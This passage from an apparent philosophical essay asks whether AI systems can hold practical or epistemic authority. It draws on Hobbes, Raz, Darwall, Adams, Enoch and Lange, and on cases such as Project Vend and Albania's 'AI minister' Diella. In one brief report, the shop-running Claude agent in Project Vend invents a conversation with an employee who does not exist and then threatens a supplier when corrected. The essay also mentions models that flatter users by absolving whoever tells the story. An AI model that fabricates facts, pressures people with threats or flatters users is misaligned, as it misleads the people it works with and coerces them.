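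Anthropic similarly writes that it does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, or to encourage a reliance that people would not endorse on reflection. But it also describes commercial success as central to its mission. This is the conflict of interest that concerned Hobbes, whose first condition for a good counsellor is that his ends should not be inconsistent with those of the person he advises. The companies' rules describe how they want their assistants to behave despite this conflict, but don't show that training has succeeded. The experiments in which models absolved whoever was telling the story also suggest a danger of flattery. An assistant that flatters users into coming back is not exhorting them, because it doesn't press its advice, but that advice may still suit the company better than the user.

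A father or an army officer with the right to command may also exhort people, and Hobbes thinks that humanity requires him to sweeten orders for hard work by giving them in "the tune and phrase of counsel". A friendly message from a firm's AI agent could therefore be an order. Owens notes that employers often deliberately leave it unclear whether they are asking or ordering. Software that writes politely by default may create the same uncertainty without anyone intending it.

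### When an agent gives people work

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the experiment, Project Vend, that June. The AI agent chose stock, set prices and answered customers. It depended on people for physical work, so it emailed Andon Labs when it wanted someone to restock the shop. According to its instructions, Andon Labs charged by the hour for such work.

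At one point the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. A dissatisfied customer might threaten a supplier this way, whereas a superior would more naturally tell a disobedient subordinate that he had breached his duty.

Nobody at Andon Labs had covenanted to obey Claude. The staff restocked the shop because their company had agreed to do so for the experiment. Any order to fill the fridge would have come from their employer, and Claude's emails were closer to requests. The staff did what Claude asked, but that doesn't show that it commanded them.

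Whether the freelancer who receives the message about the shop in Mill Road is in the same position depends on what she has agreed to. Hobbes points out in *De Cive* that with a contract, people first settle what someone will do and then become obliged to do it, whereas with a law they are obliged first and learn afterwards what they must do. Owens uses the same idea to distinguish a cab driver from a chauffeur. A passenger can tell his chauffeur during the journey to go somewhere else. He may agree every turn of the route with a cab driver in advance, but once the journey has begun he cannot give her new instructions about how to do her job.

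Suppose the freelancer accepts or declines each shop separately. "Photograph the shop at 12 Mill Road by noon" is then an offer, despite its imperative grammar, and if she accepts it, she has a duty to keep her agreement with the firm. If the agent later writes "Photograph the back door as well", she may refuse, since she didn't agree to it. But if she has signed up for a shift and promised to do whatever tasks the firm assigns through the agent, her obligation exists before the message about the back door arrives, so that message can be a command. The firm is its author, because her promise was to the firm.

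A person could also set an agent running with its own money and then disappear, like the owner of the loudspeaker in the tree. Freelancers might still photograph shops for the agent and receive their fees, and each would have a reason to do the work before accepting the next payment. But on Hobbes's account nobody would have commanded them, because the agent could not be an author if it is inanimate, and the freelancers would have promised obedience to no one.

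## Whether authority also requires standing and accountability

Even if an AI assistant met Raz's communication, view and identification conditions, some philosophers would still deny that it could have authority. They think Raz overlooked the relationship between an authority and its subjects, and that an authority needs standing, the position in a relationship that entitles someone to make demands and to hold others to them.

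### The right to demand

Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, illustrates standing with a man who steps on a woman's foot. Her pain is a reason for him to move, and any passer-by could point it out. But she can also demand that he move. Her demand gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which exists only because she has the standing to address it to him. If he ignores her, he must answer to her. Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Darwall also gives bystanders standing, since anyone, as a representative of the moral community, may blame the man.

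Darwall thinks all practical authority works this way. He holds that four notions imply one another: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, a second-personal reason to comply, and accountability for not complying. Facts that involve none of the four can't establish any of them, so neither a person's expertise nor the good results of following her can give her authority.

Requiring standing and accountability conflicts with Raz's normal justification thesis, which bases authority on how well people conform to their reasons by following it. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A manager might make her staff more punctual by blaming whoever arrives last, but that benefit wouldn't show that the person had done anything wrong. Similarly, treating someone's directives as binding may be beneficial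 even when they aren't binding.

Darwall gives the example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" A heavy sleeper might do better by treating the recording as an order. Darwall denies that this gives the clock authority or makes the sleeper blameworthy for dozing off again. He says the same would be true if the sleeper hired a person to stand by the bed and say those words.

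In another example, quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011), Darwall imagines that he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him, yet he has no duty to obey her.

Raz agreed in 2010 that the expert has no authority, but he denied that his thesis implies she does. He argued that once she has named a pension fund, and Darwall believes her because she is an expert, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so the thesis no longer applies. McBride reads this reply as also requiring that the client be able to know that the expert knows better. Raz thinks the case is different when a directive does more than report an expert's opinion, as when it coordinates people or draws a precise line where their reasons leave only a vague one.

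If Raz is right, an AI assistant could not exercise practical authority through much of what it offers, even if it met his capacity conditions. Its advice on pensions or medicines would make it at most a theoretical authority. A traffic program might exercise practical authority. Suppose two roads into a city are equally quick until one fills up, and the program sends half the drivers down each. Before it assigns a driver to the northern road, she has no more reason to take that road than the other, so the assignment isn't advice she could have got from an expert.

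But Raz's reply doesn't deal with the sleeper, who already knows that he should get up but won't do it unless he treats the voice as binding. The test under the thesis is whether he would conform better to his reasons by treating it that way. Raz can exclude the clock because it has no view about when anyone should get up, but he can't exclude the hired person on that ground, since she is able to have such a view.

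Raz could use an answer he gave about a cookery class. A student decides to stop following the teacher's instructions, and the teacher seems to have no right to insist. Raz explains that making one's own decisions is part of a good life, so it may be better for the student to decide for himself. Darwall changes the example so that the student wants only to cook as well as possible, and he still finds that the teacher has no right to demand obedience. Raz also says that he and Darwall are explaining different things, since he is interested in how someone can impose a new duty, whereas the woman with the injured foot is demanding that the man respect a duty he already has. That is true of the injured foot case, but it doesn't help with the hired person, whose order would have to create a new duty.

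### Authority without anyone in charge

Star and Delmas accept that even an alarm clock might have authority, a conclusion Darwall thinks absurd. They begin with a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. If the coach orders him to get up at seven, they think the order can replace his reasons for staying in bed. Others could call him imprudent for ignoring it, but might not blame him morally.

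They suspect that people resist this conclusion because we are rarely in a position to know what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know, and her student had good grounds for believing that she did, they would call her a genuine authority over him. An alarm clock that reliably gets people to act on their reasons might then count as an authority too.

A defender of Darwall could say that the coach's authority comes from the contract. Star and Delmas therefore compare the coach with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about someone and now tells her to change her life. They say that Raz can explain why the stranger lacks authority without mentioning contracts, because she has no well-grounded trust in him. But the stranger could give her grounds for trust by proving that his advice to hundreds of people had turned out well. She would then have good reason to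 listen, yet it would still be odd to say that he had acquired a right to give her orders.

The paper ends with what it calls a minimalist account of authority, which Star developed. On this account, practical authority is simply authority over what people do, as theoretical authority is authority over what they believe. A directive need not consist of words. If someone in front of you is in pain, that fact directs you to help. A command is another fact that can give people a reason to act.

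On this account, almost anything can have authority, including machines. Thin ice has authority over a skater if it gives her a good enough reason to keep off it, and a risk score or navigation app has authority whenever its output gives someone a good enough reason to act. However, the account doesn't explain how a harbour master's closure notice differs from a gale. Both give the skipper a reason to stay in port, but only the notice makes leaving a breach of duty. Star and Delmas can reply that a command gives a derivative reason, but they would still have to explain what makes a command binding, which is what Raz and Darwall disagree about.

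### Chefs, teachers and parents

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz also criticises Raz. In *The Role of Authority*, he argues that authority has no characteristic job, and that even if it did, being able to do that job would not be enough to give someone authority. He proposes looking instead at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent. On his view, justifying someone's authority requires justifying the practice the role belongs to.

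Hershovitz elsewhere describes authority as power over another person's rights and responsibilities. In an excerpt from his 2022 book in Lit Hub's *Parenting 101*, he explains that washing the dishes isn't his son's job until he tells him to do it. After that, he can be angry if the dishes stay dirty. He also explains Raz's view with the example of a baking class, where someone who knows nothing about baking has good reason to do what the instructor says.

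A small change to the baking class shows why roles might matter. Suppose one of the students is a retired pastry chef who bakes better than the instructor. The other students would make better bread by following her, but if she started giving them orders, they could fairly tell her that she isn't the teacher.

A follower of Raz can explain much of this without adding a condition. If two people give orders in one kitchen, the students won't know whom to follow, and they may not know that the pastry chef is better. The role of teacher settles whom they should follow. But this explanation makes the teacher's authority depend on the confusion a rival would cause. If the pastry chef whispered instructions to a single student who knew how good she was and whose work affected nobody else, Raz's thesis would give her a fairly strong claim to authority over that student. On Hershovitz's approach,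 she would have a claim only if some justified practice gave her one.

Raz's independence condition might also exclude her, if the student would do better to learn from his own mistakes. That reply won't work in every case, because some students only want a good loaf.

### Commands as demands for deference

Darwall bases authority on a theory of morality as a whole. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, tries to reach a similar result with fewer assumptions by asking what happens between two people when one commands the other. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives drivers a duty to stop, but she hasn't commanded them. A traffic officer, like Grice's waving policeman, relies on drivers recognising her intention, in this case to impose a duty. If a driver takes the signal for a joke or a request, it fails as a command.

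This brings back the demanding reading of "communicate" on new grounds. It also seems too lenient on the driver, who would escape a duty just by misunderstanding. Adams could avoid this by counting what the driver should have recognised as well as what he did recognise. The officer would still need the intention, or an institution would need to supply it for her.

Adams also emphasises that obeying people makes us vulnerable to them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their routines by his daily walk. If he stayed at home one day, he would inconvenience them, but they couldn't complain of betrayal, because he didn't know they relied on him. If he had demanded that they rely on his walk, they could complain. A driver who trusts a navigation app is in much the same position as the neighbours, whereas a soldier under orders has done what someone demanded of him.

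From this Adams derives four conditions, each of which someone must meet to have authority over another person:

- **Duty:** the subject already has a duty that is important enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- **Precedence:** she is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the authority than by following her own judgment.
- **Acceptance:** the authority understands and accepts that it has authority, along with responsibility for its commands.
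- **Trustworthiness:** the authority is competent enough, and committed enough to the right reasons, given how vulnerable the subject becomes by deferring.

The precedence condition is essentially Raz's normal justification thesis, applied only to duties. The duty condition is weaker than Hobbes's requirement of a prior obligation to obey, because a duty other than obedience, such as a duty to help an injured person, can satisfy it.

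In Adams's main example, two friends, one of them a doctor, are hiking far from help when they find several unconscious, badly injured people. The other friend has a duty to help, and the doctor knows how, accepts responsibility and can be trusted, so he must do as she says. But Adams says that if she is mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she has no authority, and her friend should check her instructions for himself as far as he can.

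A follower of Raz could answer that a doctor who cares more about her research will probably give worse instructions, so the normal justification thesis already explains the difference. To test this, suppose her research requires the patients to survive, and her friend knows her instructions are the best available. It would be wrong of him to ignore them. Adams can agree, having said something similar about governments. If a government doesn't recognise its responsibilities to its citizens, they may still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals because the rules are a good guide to safe storage, but the government isn't entitled to demand that they do.

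Adams and Raz may agree about what people should do and still disagree about who has authority. This makes the acceptance condition hard to test, and one might object that the condition describes conscientious authority rather than authority in general. Adams compares authority with parenthood because parents who abuse a child lose their powers over the child. The comparison shows that someone can forfeit authority through gross failure, but it doesn't clearly show that a young father who has never thought about his responsibilities lacks the authority to tell his daughter to keep away from the stove.

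The duty condition has the clearest consequences for machines. Adams lists reliable computers among the things that critics fear would have authority on Raz's account. Adams's own account denies authority to many of them, whatever their capacities, because their users have no relevant duty. The woman whose brother wants a loan probably has no duty to lend or to refuse, and a tourist has no duty to reach her hotel quickly. An ambulance driver does have a duty to reach the hospital quickly, so Adams would have to examine the ambulance's navigation app more closely.

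### Whether an assistant could be a party to the relationship

Suppose the woman assures the earlier assistant, which meets Raz's own conditions, that she will talk to her brother before she lends him any money, but then lends it without talking to him. The assistant can easily generate "You broke your promise to me", but it is less clear whether this could be blame.

A lack of feelings would not settle the question, because a court can hold someone responsible even if, as a group agent, it has no feelings beyond those of its judges. For Darwall, the problem is that people who make demands on one another must share the same basic authority, competence and responsibility. The assistant could have the standing to blame her only if she could also hold it responsible. It would have to be able to understand a complaint against itself as a complaint, and to owe her a response.

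Similar doubts apply to forgiveness. People who forgive give up a complaint they were entitled to make, much as a creditor releases a debtor. If the woman has wronged her brother, it is for him to forgive her. If the AI agent that hires freelancers writes "Don't worry about the deadline", it could release a freelancer from her duty to deliver the photograph by noon. But she owed the photograph to the firm, so the agent would be passing on the firm's release rather than giving up a claim of its own.

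The assistant comes closest to answerability when the user asks it to justify its advice. It may give better explanations than most officials do. But someone who is answerable owes the explanation, and may have to make amends if it isn't good enough. If the advice costs the woman her savings, the assistant has no money to compensate her. Its developer can retrain it, but correcting a device is different from sanctioning it, as Butlin and Viebahn pointed out about the thermometer that recalibrates itself. Legislators could require every assistant to have an insurance fund, which would compensate her but wouldn't make the assistant responsible, just as compulsory car insurance doesn't make the car responsible.

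In 3:AM's *From the Second Person*, Darwall distinguishes expecting from predicting. By agreeing to an interview, he gave his interviewer the standing to expect answers, not just to predict them. The AI agent may predict correctly that a freelancer will photograph the shop in Mill Road by noon. To expect this in Darwall's sense, the agent would have to regard her as owing the photograph and be entitled to hold her to that. The firm has that entitlement if she agreed to do the job.

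Hershovitz's account is more favourable to machines because it doesn't obviously require the holder of a role to blame or forgive anyone. A warehouse could make a program its "shift manager" and have it assign breaks and approve holidays. But besides such functions, a manager's role normally includes duties, such as a duty to listen to grievances. If the program can't have duties, the warehouse must give them to a person, which divides the manager's role between the two. Whether the program's share carries any authority would depend on whether the divided practice is justified.

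Adams allows institutions to be trustworthy through their design, for example through a bill of rights or the separation of powers. An official then has authority by delegation, even if she isn't personally trustworthy. A firm or government could therefore use a machine that fails the acceptance and trustworthiness conditions, but any authority would belong to the institution, which as a whole would have to meet those conditions. It would need good grounds for relying on the machine, and people who take responsibility for the machine's instructions to others.

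A machine can penalise people without having any of this standing. The agent might cut a freelancer's fee or stop offering her work. *The Nature of Authority* says authority requires the threat of some such detriment, but also a claim of right that rests on a system people accept or acquiesce in. Owens (2026) likewise notes in *Authority and Agreement* that social authorities claim both that we must obey and that they may enforce their commands. These are claims of entitlement, and the ability to cut someone's fee doesn't establish them.

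The phrase "automatic authorities" can therefore mislead. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies it to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, and perhaps to systems that exercise power themselves. He thinks something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. ChatGPT and Claude seem to him to be fairly clear cases. He adds that being a moral agent requires something quite different.

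### Obeying a robot

Psychologists have long known that people will obey someone with very doubtful authority. For an experiment published in 1963, Stanley Milgram brought 40 men aged 20 to 50 to Yale University. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), each man played a "teacher" and thought he was just assisting, while two people Milgram had hired played the experimenter and the "learner". The teacher had to give the learner what he believed were electric shocks. If he hesitated, the experimenter would say "The experiment requires that you continue." Milgram reported that 26 of the 40 continued to the strongest shock.

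Cormier and colleagues (2013) and Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) adapted this kind of experiment to robots, replacing the shocks with dull computer work. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews such research and reports that people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did.

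The review describes the evidence on robots' authority as mixed. In one experiment, participants were more likely to comply with a robot that they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, participants worked with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. Agrawal and Williams found that people complied more often with a robot security guard they perceived as more human-like, but several other studies found that human likeness made no significant difference. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and suggested that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish. This last result bears most directly on Darwall's view, because punishing people is a way of holding them accountable.

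Some newer experiments measure compliance with requests or conformity rather than obedience. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a short or a tall robot approached participants who had finished a task and were waiting for their credits. It carried a tablet inviting them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. They defined compliance as doing what someone asks while having the option to refuse, which makes it a response to a request. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied conformity in moral decisions by randomly assigning 165 people to a control group, a human group or one of two AI groups, one of which involved the AI's reasoning. People who conform may simply treat an answer as evidence, as they would an expert's opinion.

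Even complete obedience would not show that a robot had legitimate authority. Most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed to the end, and nobody concludes that the experimenter had the right to order shocks.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sociological sense and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee that people will accept a power as rightful. He cites social media platforms, which gave people far more ways to speak and organise but faced a crisis of trust over their right to set the rules. Obedience is at most weak evidence that people recognise an authority. They may do what a robot says out of politeness, curiosity or boredom, or, in a laboratory, because they think they are obeying the researchers who put it there. We would learn more by asking them whether they would have done wrong by stopping, and whom they would have wronged, than by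 measuring how long they obeyed.

Recognition in Abiri's sense does not meet Darwall's and Adams's requirements, because sincerely believing that a robot has authority does not give it any. Adams also requires recognition to be mutual, so the robot would have to understand that its orders make people vulnerable.

### A minister made of software

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave software the title of minister, which normally carries a great deal of authority. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026), he unveiled an avatar called Diella at the start of his fourth term and presented it as an "AI minister" that would oversee public procurement and make it more transparent.

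A title can confer standing when whoever grants it has the power to do so. A footballer becomes captain because the manager says so, and the referee then treats her as captain. It is doubtful whether Rama had the power to make Diella a minister. An opinion piece in European Western Balkans (2025) argued that the appointment had no constitutional basis because Albanian law makes no provision for an AI minister. If that is right, the title gives Diella no standing as a minister.

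In a later dispute, the state has had to answer for Diella. In February 2026, Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* reported that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company in the Administrative Court in Tirana, alleging that the state had used her face and voice unlawfully. Her case concerns her likeness, so the court could decide it without ruling on whether Diella is legally a minister. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* also reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators, and investigators can call those people, rather than Diella, to account.

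Even if Diella's appointment were valid, the software would not meet Darwall's and Adams's conditions unless it could answer for its decisions. Hershovitz's account would depend on whether Albania had a justified practice in which software could hold a minister's role. Parliaments question ministers and can force them out, and a minister who awards a contract to her cousin may lose her career or go to prison. Albania could make other people answer for Diella's decisions in these ways, but those people would then be doing that part of a minister's job.

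Suppose Diella rejects a construction company's bid to build a road. If a procurement agency with the legal power to reject bids adopts the rejection as its own, the company must respect the decision and can appeal against the agency, and Diella's title makes no difference. If nobody with that power adopts it, calling the software a minister doesn't give the company a duty to accept the rejection.

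## Why capacity should matter if following the machine works

Suppose software like Diella chose road builders far better than any official could. A country that followed its choices would get better roads, and Raz justifies authority by benefits of this kind. It seems odd to deny the software authority because it lacks a capacity that made no difference to the roads. If authority exists to help people act on their reasons, conditions that exclude something so helpful may be too strong.

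### Two equally accurate sources

A skipper decides each morning whether to take her boat out. On her own, she decides rightly on 70 mornings in 100, given the weather, her crew's safety and the money she needs. If she does whatever a retired pilot on the quay tells her, she decides rightly on 90. She would do equally well by always following a screen in the harbour office that displays "Sail" or "Stay". The program behind it combines wind, pressure and wave readings with records of past voyages, but has no views about what skippers ought to do.

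The normal justification thesis supports the pilot's authority and the program's equally, because following either improves her decisions by the same amount. The argument for preemption also applies equally to both, since if she cannot spot their mistakes, overruling either one makes her decisions worse by the same amount. Yet under the view condition, the pilot can be an authority and the program cannot.

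Raz's condition that an authority must have a view does not require a skipper to follow only sources that could have authority. If it did, it would be dangerous, because she would make five more mistakes in every 100 mornings if we lowered the pilot's score to 85. The condition implies that the program cannot give her a duty, but she may still have excellent reason to follow it. This answers the charge that the condition is dangerous, but the condition then seems to make no practical difference.

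McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) raises a similar problem about a car's GPS. A driver might be justified in letting its directions replace her own reasons for choosing a route. McMyler doubts that Raz would call the GPS an authority, but he observes that Raz's defence of authority "doesn't appeal to anything explicitly agential".

Capacity might matter because having views makes a source more reliable, but Raz meant the view condition as more than a rule of thumb for finding reliable sources. Suppose a crewman falls ill and needs the hospital on the mainland. The pilot can take this into account, while the program has no input for it. This makes the pilot more accurate, and the difference would show up in the scores if we counted enough unusual mornings. But a program that handled those mornings just as well would still fail the view condition.

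### Whether only an agent can aim to bind

McMyler finds a better answer in the definition of a normative power in Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms*. A person uses such a power when they change what someone has reason to do through a type of act that people generally perform only if they want that change. The person need not want the change themselves, so someone can make a binding contract without realising it, because people generally sign such documents in order to be bound.

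McMyler reads the normal justification thesis as a test of whether an attempt to use this power succeeds, which assumes that somebody has made one. Raz's wording supports this reading, since the thesis concerns how to show that "a person has authority over another person". The program doesn't try to bind anyone, so there is no attempt that its accuracy could make successful.

This answer also excludes the pilot if he only gives advice, since "I'd stay in today" doesn't impose a duty, just as the harbour master's remark over lunch didn't. So having a view does not by itself make him better able than the program to create duties. To create one, he would have to say something like "You are not to sail" and mean it to bind her.

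Even then, someone who cares only about results can still ask why the attempt matters, since the skipper decides rightly on 90 mornings whether the pilot orders or advises. In "The Problem of Authority", Raz describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. A skipper who obeys the pilot lets the pilot's will settle what she does. The program has no will, so following it does not raise this problem. On this view, accuracy helps to justify submitting to a person, but it only makes a source worth following when there is nobody to submit to.

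That seems right about the program alone, but somebody may be using it to influence the skipper. Suppose the harbour's insurer has adjusted it to display "Stay" whenever an accident would be expensive. If she follows the screen, she is subject to the insurer's will without knowing it. That subjection needs justifying at least as much as obeying the pilot does.

### Revealing, triggering and giving reasons

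In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch distinguishes three ways people give one another reasons. A friend who points out that insulting a colleague will sour the atmosphere at work only reveals a reason that was already there. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a new reason to buy less, but only because they already had a reason to save money. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. When he asks a colleague to read his draft, he seems to give the colleague a reason in a stronger sense, which he calls robust. In *Because I Said So*, Edmundson quotes Enoch's later thesis that legitimate authority is "the power to robustly give duties".

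Enoch's conditions for attempting robust reason-giving resemble Grice's account of instructions. The speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason, and intend that reason to depend on her recognising his intention. A program without intentions cannot do this. On an ordinary morning the screen only reveals reasons. Enoch remarks that an impersonal indicator of danger gives us the same reason to act as a benevolent person's warning. If "Stay" is a reliable sign of a gale, the gale is the skipper's reason to stay in.

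An instrument can also trigger reasons. If the skipper's insurance lapses whenever she sails while the screen says "Stay", that word gives her a reason to stay in port even on a calm day, because she already had a reason to keep her insurance.

The right intentions would not be enough to create a duty, as Enoch shows with an example from David Estlund. A brutal dictator's son "orders" you to do something, and his father will hurt innocent people if you refuse. The boy intends to give you a reason and succeeds, but he has only triggered the reason you already had to prevent a disaster. For him to give you a reason robustly, you would also need a standing reason to do as he intends. The same would be true of a machine with intentions. Enoch suggests that the service conception is best understood as explaining when people have such standing reasons, which fits McMyler's reading of the normal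 justification thesis.

However, a defender of machine authority can use Enoch's account, because he concludes that robust reason-giving is a special kind of triggering. If the skipper has a standing reason to do whatever improves her decisions, the screen seems to trigger it just as the pilot's order does. Enoch would answer that the speaker's intentions make orders and requests special. If he asks a colleague to read his draft, and the colleague does so only to please the head of department, who overheard, the request has not worked as Enoch intended. A threat, by contrast, succeeds completely even if the victim treats it as a mere warning. These cases show that requests and threats work differently, but not that the speaker's intentions add any weight to the hearer's reasons.

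Edmundson thinks Enoch's conditions are too strong. He argues that people cannot easily choose which of their reasons to act on, any more than the subjects of a psychology experiment could stop thinking of a white bear when told not to. He adds that people who give orders often don't care why others comply. But the program still would not qualify if the conditions were relaxed in this way, because Edmundson also holds that an attempt to exercise authority involves an intention.

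He also warns that giving someone a duty is much harder than giving them a reason, and that we can ignore many reasons without doing wrong. So even if the screen and the pilot give the skipper equally good reasons to stay in, neither has necessarily given her a duty.

### Whether the difference is only a label

Whether we call the program an authority matters little when a decision affects only the skipper and she cannot spot the program's mistakes that morning, since she should follow it anyway. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, objects that meeting the normal justification thesis only gives people reasons to believe that they may act *as if* something were an authority. The skipper can get the whole benefit by acting as if the program bound her. But Placani's objection applies equally to the pilot, so it counts against Raz's thesis and doesn't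 defend the view condition.

The difference matters in practice when the skipper knows that a source is wrong. Suppose the screen displays "Stay" one morning, but she can see that its wind gauge has jammed. The display no longer gives her any reason to stay in, because doing what a faulty instrument displays has no value of its own. Now suppose the harbour master has closed the harbour because of the same jammed gauge. Most people would say that the skipper should ask the harbour master to reopen it and wait for an answer. Edmundson argues that authority can succeed only if people tolerate modest errors like this one. He infers that obeying a legitimate authority must have some value of its own, as keeping a promise can even if there was no good reason to make it.

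A machine may therefore be more useful to the skipper if it has no authority over her. If she could recognise four of the program's ten mistakes with certainty, she could overrule it on those mornings and be right on 94 mornings instead of 90. A duty to obey the screen would stop her. A follower of Raz could reply that no authority would bind her on those four mornings, since she does better by judging for herself. But then the mistaken closure would have to bind her for some reason other than better decisions, such as other crews' reliance on the channel being empty.

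It also matters who has to answer for a decision. McMyler develops a suggestion by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski that a person who tells others something takes on part of the responsibility for their believing it. He thinks the same may be true of telling people what to do, and that those who obey give up part of their responsibility. Nobody can give up responsibility to an instrument. If the pilot orders the skipper out and the boat sinks, he has to answer for the order, but if she sails because the screen displays "Sail", the responsibility remains with her and the people who built, installed or recommended the program. An official who excuses a harsh decision by saying the computer made it treats the computer as if it could take some of the blame.

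### Authority over belief

Some philosophers have been more willing to grant machines theoretical authority, which they usually call epistemic authority. They ordinarily define an epistemic authority as someone who can inform us through testimony because she knows more than we do. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Rico Hauswald (2025) wants to change this definition because people also defer to things that do not testify or have no beliefs. He proposes that something is an epistemic authority if it indicates the truth about a matter so strongly that people should believe what it suggests. Under this definition, AI systems can qualify on the same terms as people.

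Bell objects that a tree's rings would qualify too, since they reliably indicate its age. He thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. Someone who agreed with Hauswald might accept the result, because a forester who counts an oak's rings has as much reason to believe the answer as one who asks a botanist. It would be much stranger to conclude that the oak had authority over what the forester does.

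Bell also doubts that the new definition helps anyone choose between two AI systems. He would compare their track records and biases, as we compare those of human experts, without deciding whether either system is an authority.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities if this requires being better placed and more reliable, but does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate. He finds it compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. Other philosophers might instead keep that requirement and exclude AI systems because they lack beliefs. Lange's argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that a very accurate scanner is only a very good instrument.

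Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny in *Experts or Authorities?* that accuracy can give AI systems genuine expertise. They allow such systems only weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. That requirement is easier to defend for human experts who ask us to trust them than for everything we can learn from, since we can rely on a thermometer without being able to blame it.

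Lange also asks how far people should defer to a system that does qualify. One view is that its output should replace the user's own reasons for belief. He worries that users would wrongly assume the system had already considered what they knew, and that they would find it hard to notice when it had misled them. They might also give up their own reasons and receive none in exchange. Lange prefers to treat the output as a weighty reason alongside the user's other reasons. In his account, users defer by default but reconsider in any of four situations:

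- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

On most mornings, a skipper who followed Lange's rule would act exactly as she would if the program's output replaced her own reasons. The exceptions help her only if she corrects more of the program's mistakes than she adds of her own. If she corrects three of its ten mistakes and wrongly overrules one of its 90 right answers, she decides rightly on 92 mornings. If she still corrects three but wrongly overrules five, she decides rightly on 88, two fewer than if she had always followed the program. This count leaves out Lange's argument that experts who keep using their own judgment retain the skill they need when a system fails.

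Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as epistemic authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its area, continuing checks on its reliability, and ways for users to notice when they should stop deferring. He says narrow medical-imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general assistant would not meet these requirements just by becoming more capable, because some of them depend on people checking it.

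### Whether the argument carries over to action

For many beliefs, reliability is nearly everything we want from an authority. The temperature does not depend on anyone reporting it, and if a thermometer and a meteorologist are equally accurate about it, they give us equally good reason to believe what they indicate. McMyler remarks that the difference between obeying a legitimate authority and following a GPS device is clearer than the difference between believing a climate scientist and believing a thermometer.

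But duties often depend on someone imposing them. Suppose that only one boat at a time can safely use the channel, and six skippers want to leave on the same tide. Until somebody sets an order, there is no fact about whose turn comes third, so no program can be 90% accurate about it. When the harbour master announces an order, it becomes one skipper's turn to go third. A source can be reliable only if there is a right answer independent of what it says, but the power to impose duties is especially valuable where there is no such answer.

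A program could still list the six boats in random order, and the skippers might all follow the list. Leaving out of turn would then endanger the others, so each skipper would have a duty to wait. In Enoch's terms, the list would have triggered their existing duty not to endanger one another. If they stopped following the list, it would no longer give them a duty to wait. A system without views can therefore provide some of the coordination that people value authority for, even if it has no authority itself.

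McMyler gives another reason to be careful about moving from belief to action. Raz accepted that an expert's advice should preempt a person's own assessment of the evidence. But he defined preemptive reasons as reasons not to *act* on certain other reasons, and McMyler doubts that belief has any counterpart. Whether to act on a reason is a question about what to do, whereas whether it is raining is not. If McMyler is right, experts do not affect what we should believe in the way Raz thought rulers affect what we should do.

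A person can also follow someone without obeying them. McMyler imagines copying a neighbour's gardening techniques. He might stop working out for himself when to prune his roses and do what she does, but he wouldn't be obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. The skipper can follow the screen in the same way. Lange's case for relying on machines that have no beliefs supports following the screen if the program is accurate enough, but it does not show that she has a duty to obey.

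### What a machine without authority can be

The child-welfare score can be evidence. Leaving aside the managers' rule, a caseworker should weigh an 8 with everything else she knows, and she may learn from it that she has a duty to investigate. That duty comes from her job and the child's need for protection. If she discovers that malicious reports produced the score, she may no longer have that duty, even though the screen still shows an 8.

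A tourist uses her navigation app to reach a destination she has chosen. If she decides to stay where she is for lunch, the instruction "turn left" no longer gives her any reason to turn. A soldier with a duty to march, by contrast, still has that duty if he loses interest in the destination.

If Lange is right, a well-tested medical-imaging program can be an expert source. A patient may have good reason to believe that it has found a tumour without studying the scan herself. She still has to decide whether to have surgery, and that decision also depends on the risks she is willing to take and what she wants from the rest of her life. The program's accuracy about tumours does not oblige her to have the operation.

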